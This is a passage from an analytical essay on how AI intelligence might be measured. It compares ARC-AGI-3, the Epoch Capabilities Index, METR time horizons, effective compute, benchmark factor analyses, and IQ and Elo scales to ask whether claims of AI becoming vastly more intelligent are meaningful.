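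Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the newest, a set of small video games. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys, can sometimes click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge from books and the internet should help little. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, and the foundation holds back two more sets of 55 for official evaluations and competitions.

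The foundation measures efficiency by counting actions. For each level it takes a baseline from people playing the game for the first time, divides that baseline by the number of actions the AI system used, and squares the result. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. Level scores range from 0% to 115%, which limits how far a system can rise above the baseline:

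| Actions used, compared with the human baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| Four times as many | 6% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| The same number | 100% |
| 7% fewer | 115% |
| Half as many | 115% |
| A tenth as many | 115% |

The ceiling is therefore only just above the human level. Once a system uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, further improvement doesn't raise its score. The score for a whole game is an average over its levels that gives later ones more weight, so it can't exceed 115% either. A ceiling this low is reasonable for a test whose stated purpose is to measure the remaining gap between AI and human-level general intelligence, but it means the test can't show whether a system is ten or a thousand times better than a person.

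Removing the cap would not help much, because every level takes some minimum number of moves. If people need 40 actions and the shortest solution takes 20, even a perfect player that guessed all the rules immediately would be only twice as efficient as people. The foundation also designs its games so that people can finish them in about 20 minutes, which leaves out anything too hard for people.

Action counts also reveal little about how efficiently a system uses computation, though they do measure how efficiently it uses its experience of the game. The foundation says it made an "opinionated decision" to fold data, time, computing power and risk into the number of actions. But a system's internal reasoning does not count as an action, so a system that uses a data centre's worth of computation on each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves on a laptop.

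Chollet's underlying idea leaves more room above human performance than the games do. Someone could compare how much text a person and a machine each need to learn a language, and a machine that needed a thousandth as much could fairly be credited with a thousandfold advantage on that task. However, Genewein and colleagues note that the theory behind AIXI limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data. Nobody knows how far above human performance that limit is, and the same is true of the limit on the Legg-Hutter score.

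### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers mostly measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks usually scored as a percentage correct. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because early systems all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Averaging several benchmarks can mislead, because developers don't test every system on the same ones and a system could get a high average by taking easy tests.

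The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with both problems by estimating how difficult each benchmark is at the same time as how able each system is. It relies on a method called benchmark stitching, from Ho and colleagues (2025), which Genewein and colleagues recommend as a sound basis for extrapolating AI capabilities. The method assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

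where C is the capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores that systems have actually obtained. Examiners use similar models to compare students who sat different papers.

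A small invented example shows how the stitching works. Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one and a hard one, and that three systems have taken them:

- System X scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals the difficulty of that benchmark.
- System Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 points above X. It scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, which must therefore be 2 points above Y.
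- System Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so it is 2 points above Y and 4 points above X.

X and Z have never taken the same test, but Y has taken both tests, so X and Z can be placed on one scale. If X took the hard benchmark, it should score about 2%. Real data must include many such overlaps, because α differs between benchmarks and the scores are noisy.

The formula sets no upper limit on C, so the index could in principle measure a system far beyond humans. In practice it depends on benchmarks that the best systems still partly fail. If a system gets everything right, its results fit any sufficiently high value of C, so nobody can tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than the hardest test requires. The index can therefore keep rising only as long as people or machines can write harder questions and verify the answers.

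The index also lacks a human reference point. People could take the same tests and receive a value of C, but a typical person would score close to zero on research mathematics and might do well on visual puzzles that are hard for machines, so the result would depend heavily on which benchmarks Epoch AI included. The index has no natural zero either, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the numbers by convention, and a system with twice the index of another is not necessarily twice as capable.

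### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which is the length of task that a system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled human takes to do it, so a system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

To find the horizon, METR needs a collection of tasks of very different lengths, from seconds to many hours. People with the relevant skills work through tasks while METR times them, and these human baselines give each task its length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the results:

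probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls, and H is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives ½ when t equals H. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would succeed at 89% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes. A stated time horizon therefore has to include the success rate.

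The horizon has an intuitive unit and its formula sets no ceiling, but METR lacks tasks long enough to measure very long horizons. Ord reports that the longest take people about 16 hours, and that METR says its current set can't be used to estimate horizons beyond that. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to time someone doing each one. Every baseline for a month-long task takes a month of skilled work, and more if some people fail.

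Ord thinks the limitation would remain even with an endless supply of tasks and immortal people to time on them. He compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake. If that chance is 99%, its 50% horizon is about 69 hours. If it is 99.99%, the horizon is about 6,900 hours. This hundredfold increase comes from removing nearly all of the failures that used to occur about once in a hundred hours of work. A system that never fails has an infinite horizon.

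A system with an infinite horizon would be a great achievement, but it would be perfectly reliable only at the kind of task in the collection, mostly routine professional computer work. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Other systems might be much better at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with far less computation.

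METR defines a task's length as the time humans take to do it, which causes a further difficulty for the claim about orders of magnitude. A task that no human can do has no length, so a system would get no credit for solving it. The horizon also doesn't give a typical human a score. A system with a 100-hour horizon is not a hundred times as intelligent as a person, since people can also do 100-hour tasks. To express its horizon as a multiple of a human's, someone would have to measure how often people succeed at tasks of each length and calculate a human horizon by the same method.

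### Effective compute and research labour

Economists and others who model self-improving AI often let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or for the effective compute available to it, which avoids the need to measure intelligence. Effective compute is the physical amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm achieves the same results with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

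Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year, hardware improvements give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this estimate conservative but stress that each factor is uncertain. Researchers estimate the algorithmic factor by tracking how much computation it takes to match a fixed standard of performance, such as that of a well-known image-recognition system from 2012. The result depends on the standard they choose.

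Effective compute can express large multiples. If it grew tenfold each year, it would increase by a factor of ten billion in a decade, enough to run more copies of every AI system now running than there are people on Earth. Physical limits exist but are far away. Once AI can do research as well as a person, modellers can also convert effective compute into labour by multiplying computation by the efficiency of the AI that runs on it. They can then compare it with human labour by estimating how many human researchers the machines replace.

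But labour can increase without researchers becoming more intelligent, and Ord says that a model of this kind describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as roughly a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. A model of how intelligence itself grows would still be missing.

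Some of the gap might close if large numbers of AI systems become intelligent as a group. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a system does not make any single copy more intelligent, but they think a well-organised collective might be far more capable than its members. Hutter is less confident. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single insects, but he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals making a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

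Giving a single system more effective compute could allow more training or longer reasoning, but how much capability this would add is uncertain. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, a ten-billion-fold increase in compute gives a ten-billion-fold increase in capability. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute, the same increase gives only ten steps. Genewein and colleagues consider anything between these cases possible. They also warn that adding computation to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that the large gains have come from searching more cleverly.

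Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics and programming. Where no such check exists, performance might level off no matter how much computation is available. Effective compute could then go to infinity, a singularity in the mathematical sense, while AI remained worse than humans at some intellectual tasks.

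### The measures compared

Whether the hyperbolic claim is possible can depend on the measure. Growth by a factor of a billion is an ordinary forecast for effective compute. The same growth is impossible on ARC-AGI-3, and it is possible on the Legg-Hutter score only if people score less than a billionth of the maximum. Evidence about one measure therefore supports a claim about another only if we also assume something about how the two are related.

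| Measure | Breadth | Upper bound | Human reference point | Practicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | Every computable environment | 1, or 1/h times the human score | Exists in theory, but nobody knows h | Impossible to compute exactly |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency, as tested by ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar grid games | 115% of the human baseline | First-time human players | Easy to run on new systems |
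| Epoch Capabilities Index | The benchmarks that Epoch AI includes | None in the formula; in practice, the hardest benchmarks | None built in | Works from existing test results |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly professional computer tasks | None in the formula; about 16 hours in practice | A human time for each task, but no human score | Costly for long tasks |
| Effective compute or research labour | Resources and efficiency, not performance across tasks | Distant physical limits | Number of human researchers replaced | Possible to estimate, with wide uncertainty |

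## Whether one number can stand for general intelligence

The measures in the last section all reduce an AI system's abilities to a single number. This loses little if those abilities rise and fall together. Otherwise, two systems with the same number may have very different abilities, and how fast the number grows may depend on how someone chose to combine them. Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for more than a century.

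### The common factor in human test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to have an above-average memory. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. Researchers measure its strength as a correlation, which is 0 when scores on one test don't help predict scores on another and 1 when the two rise together in a straight line. Ilić and Gignac note in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that the average correlation between human mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

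Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, g, lies behind the pattern. Factor analysis is a family of methods for finding such quantities. A close relative, principal component analysis, first rescales the tests so that each has an average of 0 and the same spread. It then finds the weighted average of the scores that varies most from person to person. If there are K tests and every pair has a correlation of r, this weighted average accounts for

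(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

of the total variation. Ten tests with correlations of 0.45 give 50.5%, and five tests with the same correlations give 56%, so a shorter set of tests makes the common factor look stronger. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the typical share in human data at 40 to 60%.

g is a summary of differences between people. It isn't an amount of something that a psychologist could find by testing one person, because one set of scores has no correlations. It also carries no information about how able the group is as a whole. If everyone's scores doubled overnight, all the correlations would stay the same, and so would the share of variation that g explains. Ilić and Gignac point out that general intelligence in this sense appears at every level of ability, so a population of feeble AI systems could have a very strong general factor.

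Krakauer separates two ideas that often share a name. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern of correlated test scores, and the evidence for it is good. Versions of g derived from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Psychological g is a single capacity, such as the efficiency of a person's neurons, that supposedly causes the pattern. Its existence is much more contentious, because scores can correlate without a common cause.

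### Correlations without a common cause

One rival explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other develop. Reading well makes it easier to learn facts, and knowing more facts makes the next book easier to read. Suppose two abilities, x and y, start from unrelated advantages, u and v, and each gains a quarter of the other's level:

x = u + ¼y

y = v + ¼x

The solution is x = (16u + 4v)/15 and y = (4u + 16v)/15. Each ability now depends on both advantages, so the two abilities correlate. If u and v are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is 0.47, which is within the human range even though nothing in the model corresponds to g.

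Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916, that every test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. If there are 100 independent processes and each of two tests uses a random 50, the tests will share about 25 of them, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

These explanations predict similar correlations but different kinds of growth. If g is a common cause, raising it raises every ability. In the mutualist example, raising u by 15 points raises x by 16 but y by only 4. If Thomson was right, improving one process helps only with tasks that use it. We can't tell from the correlations alone which would happen in a system that is improving itself.

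### Factor analyses of AI systems

Researchers can treat AI systems as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark might measure a separate, unrelated ability, or a single factor might explain everything the benchmarks have in common. The results so far are closer to the second extreme, but a single factor usually doesn't explain everything.

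In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) on 27 tasks. They concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic" and identified three factors: comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Their statistical model fitted poorly, as they expected with so few systems. The factors also correlated with each other (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning), so a general factor could still underlie all three.

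Ilić and Gignac analyzed far more systems, starting with 3,862 models from a public repository and keeping 591 after removing near-duplicates. They used scores on 12 tests. They expected four distinct abilities under a general one, but that statistical model failed, and a single factor alone also fitted badly. An acceptable fit required a strong general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, much higher than in people.

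This doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems are more general than people. Ilić and Gignac note that the AI tests were unusually reliable, partly because many had hundreds of questions and the systems don't get tired. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so the set was narrower than a full human test battery. Ilić and Gignac called the common factor "artificial general ability", leaving open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge and skill.

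Later analyses also find a dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one across all the benchmarks of a public leaderboard, although some pairs, such as two that both test knowledge, remain correlated after accounting for it. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, and up to three are distinguishable from chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds only one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers the most benchmarks, finds that it takes two dimensions to predict scores withheld from the calculation. The first is a general dimension with which 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively, and the second separates subject areas.

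| Analysis | AI systems | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, explaining 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explaining 65.6%, plus a weaker one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explaining 75% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Two dimensions predict hidden scores best |
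| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component explaining 90% |

Krakauer's 90% is the highest of these figures but the least impressive, because it comes from five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and academic knowledge.

### Whether size explains the common factor

Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, and so do newer ones. If model size explains a share s of the variation in each of two tests, and the correlation between the tests is r, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is

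(r − s)/(1 − s)

Controlling for size would reduce a correlation of 0.7 between two tests to zero if size explained 70% of the variation in each test, but only to 0.57 if it explained 30%.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models and 19 short tasks. He measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Holding size fixed reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first component's share of the total variation from roughly 62% to 49%. The lower correlation is about what the formula gives if size explains 30% of the variation in a typical task, and his estimates for single tasks range from 12% to 52%. The first component's loss is substantial, but the remaining common factor is still about as strong as the human one.

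Kearns himself takes a harsher view and calls the general factor a proxy for scale. When he fitted a standard factor model, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. His own model includes size and assumes an S-shaped curve instead, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. When he kept the curve but left out size, the figures were 41%, 37% and 14%. Switching to the curve split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. The number of abilities an analyst finds can therefore depend on a technical choice about how scores rise with ability.

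Parameter count is only one part of training compute, which also depends on how much text a model processes. Kearns didn't hold compute fixed. Burnell and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of training text and any of their three factors, but their margins of error were too wide for this to mean much. Release date is a rough substitute for compute, since newer models have generally had more compute and better algorithms. Krakauer removed the upward trend over time from each of his five benchmarks, so that he compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variation, and all ten correlations remained positive. The common factor would therefore probably remain if compute were held fixed, but a direct test would be better.

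Even if scale explained the whole factor, one number might be enough as long as further scaling kept raising every ability together. The larger worry is that AI systems might improve themselves by methods that don't raise every ability together. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50).

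The common factor may already be weakening. Krakauer finds that the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers were mostly scaling up the same recipe. It explained 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, many of which reason at length before answering. But the later group has only four models, and he says the change can't be confirmed statistically. Correlations would also be weaker in a group of similar, high-scoring models simply because the models differ less.

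### Uneven ability profiles

A strong common factor shows that AI systems that do better than others in one area tend to do better in other areas too. Each system can still be much better at some tasks than at others. Suppose three systems score 30, 60 and 90 out of 100 on a mathematics test and 1, 2 and 3 out of 100 on a spatial one. The scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, yet the best system is excellent at mathematics and nearly useless at spatial tasks.

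Factor analysis also misses any weakness that all the systems share. If they all score zero on a test of long-term memory, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores, and the test drops out of the analysis. The same happens when every system gets full marks.

One way around this is to start from a list of human abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognition, puts about 16 broad abilities under g, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Krakauer writes that Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) used this theory as the basis for defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. By this kind of standard, a missing ability counts against a system even if every other system lacks it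 too.

Genewein and colleagues expect the abilities of real systems to be uneven compared with people's. Because current AI is already superhuman in many respects, they think the first system to reach the human median on most cognitive tasks will be superhuman on many of them. A single score for such a system would hide how far ahead it was on those tasks and what it still couldn't do.

Some pairs of benchmarks are only weakly correlated even when the general factor is strong. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge. Among Kearns' 19 tasks, correlations range from 0.11, between a sports quiz and a puzzle about who is telling the truth, to 0.93, between two tasks about looking up the attributes of objects. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found unevenness within a single subject too. Across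 18 models that process both images and text, scores on 24 biology tasks had an average correlation of 0.75 for tasks of the same kind but 0.53 for tasks of different kinds.

Krakauer's evidence for hidden trade-offs is weaker than it looks. After removing the general factor from his five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But his general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. With K benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation about −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five. Only the differences between pairs of benchmarks can be informative. School arithmetic was positively correlated with programming, and competition mathematics with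 graduate-level science. The negative correlation between school arithmetic and graduate-level science was about as strong in models from mid-2024 as in earlier ones, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science nearly disappeared in the later models.

### Combining uneven abilities into one number

Suppose system A scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities and system B scores 60 on all of them. Which ranks higher in general intelligence depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score, which gives low scores much more influence.

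| Way of combining | A (90, 90, 10) | B (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 25 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

A ranks above B by the arithmetic mean and below B by all the other means. These means all belong to one family, in which each score is raised to a power q, the results are averaged, and the average is raised to the power 1/q. The arithmetic mean has q = 1, the harmonic mean has q = −1, and the geometric mean is the limit as q approaches 0. A and B tie when q is about 0.8, so reducing q slightly from 1 can reverse their order.

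The choice matters even more for growth. Suppose that all three abilities start at 1, and that one rises while the other two don't change:

| Rising ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 10 | 1.499 |
| 1,000,000 | 333,334 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Infinity | Infinity | Infinity | 1.5 |

One person could see an intelligence explosion in this system, while another saw a 50% improvement that had stopped. If the rising ability, x, follows dx/dt = kx², a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, the geometric mean is g = x^(1/3). It follows dg/dt = (k/3)g⁴, so its growth exponent is 4. That is twice the arithmetic mean's exponent, yet the geometric mean stays smaller until both go to infinity on the same date.

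The right average depends on how a task uses the abilities. If a job has three stages that each take a day, and each stage depends on a different ability, the harmonic mean gives the overall speed. Making one stage instant cuts the job from three days to two, which is 1.5 times as fast. The arithmetic mean suits three separate jobs whose outputs are equally valuable and interchangeable. For a problem that any one of the abilities could solve, the highest score may be all that matters. Real work includes all of these cases, so no single average is right for all of it.

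Factor analysis doesn't settle the choice. The first component is a weighted arithmetic mean of the rescaled scores, so strength in one area offsets weakness in another, whether or not it does in practice. Its weights also depend on which tests the analyst included. Ilić and Gignac included three knowledge tests with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, which is close to counting one test three times.

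We don't need to choose an average if one system is better at everything. A system that scores 90, 80 and 70 beats B by every method in the table. If every ability were at least a thousand times the human level, and if such multiples made sense, all these means would be too. Someone who believes the hyperbolic claim could therefore avoid the aggregation problem by saying that all the relevant abilities will grow that much. But this is a stronger claim, because a single ability that grew less would make it false.

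### Whether general intelligence is a coherent quantity

Thorstad lists Prinz, Nunn and Heylighen among those who have questioned whether general intelligence is a cogent concept or whether it applies here. He finds their concerns reasonable but controversial.

One reason for doubt is that no system can be good at all possible tasks if they all count equally. Suppose the task is to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. For every string in which the next digit is 0, another is identical up to that point and continues with 1. Averaged over all possible strings, every method of prediction, including a coin toss, is right exactly half the time. People predict better than a coin toss only because the strings they actually meet have patterns. So being "generally" intelligent always means being good at some selection of tasks, and the same systems can rank differently on different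 selections.

Krakauer prefers to discuss the dimension of intelligence, meaning the number of independent directions in which abilities vary. Animals and machines could then have different forms of intelligence, in different parts of the same space, without one being simply more intelligent than another.

The Legg-Hutter score addresses the problem of equal counting by giving simpler environments more weight, which makes general intelligence a single continuum by definition. Genewein and colleagues add that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of present and future human interest. They see no conflict between a continuum and uneven abilities, because an ideal system's overall score rises smoothly with computation, while the abilities of actual systems may improve irregularly. This is a fair reply to the objection that no single quantity could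 exist, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights, and the truth of the hyperbolic claim could depend on which set is used.

Chalmers replies differently, by replacing general intelligence in the argument with a self-amplifying capacity, G. A capacity is self-amplifying if increases in it bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with that capacity. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode unless something prevents it. Other capacities that people care about, H, will explode along with G if suitably correlated with it.

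The ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate for G. Nobody has to choose how to weight the different abilities that go into it, because the research itself determines how much each one matters. If a system is brilliant at programming but can't tell which experiments are worth running, its successors will improve more slowly.

The difficulty then lies in the link between G and H. The factor analyses show that abilities have correlated across existing AI systems, most of which developers built in similar ways and tested on similar tasks. This doesn't show that raising one ability far beyond its present range would raise the others. As with effective compute and capability, H could rise in proportion to G or far more slowly. It could also level off, as the harmonic mean does at 1.5. Then AI systems would become vastly better at designing AI systems while their other abilities stopped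 improving.

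## Whether the scale supports multiples and growth rates

Even if one number could stand for general intelligence, "ten times as intelligent" might still be meaningless. A multiple or percentage is meaningful only if it is the same on every equally good scale. Water at 20°C, for example, isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C. The same increase is 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50° to 68°) and 3.5% in Kelvin, which starts from the coldest possible temperature, though all three scales are accurate.

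### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. One held that laws relating sensation to its cause were meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that the real dispute was about the word "measurement", which covers several kinds of scale. These kinds differ in which changes to the numbers leave the scale just as good.

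On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Any renumbering that keeps the order is allowed, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 10, 11. An ordinal scale is enough to express Good's claim that a machine could surpass any person, however clever.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful as well as order, but the zero and the unit are conventions. Celsius temperatures and calendar dates are examples. Any transformation x′ = ax + b with a > 0 is allowed. As Thorstad notes, Chalmers considers a machine that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two differences, so an interval scale would be enough.

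On a ratio scale, such as length, duration or count, zero means none of the quantity, and only the unit can change (x′ = ax). Multiples are meaningful because the factor a cancels when one value is divided by another. Thorstad also cites Loosemore and Goertzel, whose minimum target of general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level requires a ratio scale.

Growth rates also require a ratio scale. Suppose A doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the scale is only an interval scale, someone could add 10 to every value and get 11, 12, 14, 18 and 26. The yearly growth rates would then be 9%, 17%, 29% and 44% instead of 100% every year. Someone looking at these values would see the growth rate rise each year and might suspect hyperbolic growth, though only the position of zero has changed. A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so only the unit can change. Changing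 the unit can change k in dA/dt = kA^p, but not the growth exponent p.

Stevens concluded that researchers should use only statistics that hold under every legitimate renumbering. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which we can measure equally well in inches or centimetres. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply this rule ignore the early objections to it and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens admitted that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ordinal scores, which his rule forbids. But allowing such averages doesn't justify saying "a thousand times more intelligent" when an equally good numbering gives a factor of three.

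### IQ

The first intelligence quotients were ratios. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests use a different method that works consistently for children and adults. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people, ranks them, and converts each rank to the matching point on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people is one standard deviation above the mean and scores 115.

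The result is a ranking, though it looks like a scale with equal steps. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence to use them. Without a zero, multiples of a score have no meaning. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but if publishers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6.

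IQ also runs out of people:

| IQ | How many people score this high or higher |
|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion |

The top-ranked person on Earth would have an IQ of about 195. On the same curve, an IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean and should occur in about one person out of 10⁷⁸⁴. No population exists in which to rank such a person, so "IQ 1,000" has no defined meaning.

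Real tests stop at much lower scores. The publisher of one children's test calibrated it on 3,480 children and set a maximum score of 170, so a machine that answered every question correctly would score no higher. Even 170 is an extrapolation, because only about one child in 650,000 should reach it.

### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

Chess players have Elo ratings, which also use an arbitrary zero but contain more information than IQs. They come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength, s, and assumes that

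probability that player 1 beats player 2 = s₁/(s₁ + s₂)

The probability that player 2 wins is s₂/(s₁ + s₂). Dividing player 1's probability of winning by player 2's gives the odds, s₁/s₂. A player of strength 3 should therefore win three games for every one lost to a player of strength 1. Multiplying everybody's strength by 7 leaves the predictions unchanged, but adding 7 changes them, so strength is on a ratio scale.

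An Elo rating, R, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. Substituting this into the odds gives

odds = 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400)

Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, with a draw counted as half a win. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. A program that gains 40 points every year multiplies its odds by ten every decade.

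*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the best chess program of July 2021 a rating of 3547. The highest rating any person had reached was 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The program's rating is 23% higher, but this percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The difference of 665 points corresponds to odds of about 46 to 1 in the program's favor, provided that ratings from human and computer games are comparable.

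The 46-to-1 odds are a fact about chess games, but interpreting them as "46 times as skilled" is a further choice. Someone could instead define skill as the square of s and write the odds as the square root of the ratio of skills. All the predictions would stay the same, but the program would be about 2,100 times as skilled as Carlsen.

### Thorstad's argument from linear gains

Processor speed and memory have grown exponentially for decades. If intelligence grew in proportion to them, it would only take a continuation of existing trends for intelligence to grow exponentially too. Thorstad argues that it grows much more slowly than they do. On almost any measure of performance, he writes, exponential growth in computing has brought linear growth at best. His main evidence is the study by Thompson and colleagues, who compared computing power with performance in five fields:

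| Field | Measure | Change associated with ten times the computing power | Limit of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | None |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | None |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33°F lower | Zero error |
| Protein folding | Similarity of the predicted shape to the real one | 6.7 points higher | 100 points |
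| Oil exploration | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points higher | 100% |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. The protein figure comes from only five systems, and the oil figure comes from one company, BP, and is corrected for wells getting harder to find.

The same argument appears in a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. The post describes Elo as the "natural measure" of chess skill and notes that ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years. Thorstad expects some readers to object that none of these measures tracks intelligence closely. He invites them to supply measures that show consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has yet supplied plausible ones.

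Ord thinks that such claims about chess confuse the literature. Since Elo is the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, a paper could just as well report that chess programs are improving exponentially. Thompson and colleagues report that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. This means that their odds against a fixed opponent grew by an average of 24% a year, doubling every 3.2 years. At least for chess, these odds are the kind of measure that Thorstad asked for.

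The last three measures in the table have a ceiling, so they can't show sustained exponential growth however much the computers improve. A success rate of 10% can double three times, to 80%, but a fourth doubling would exceed 100%. Linear growth on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability is growing slowly.

### What is left of the argument

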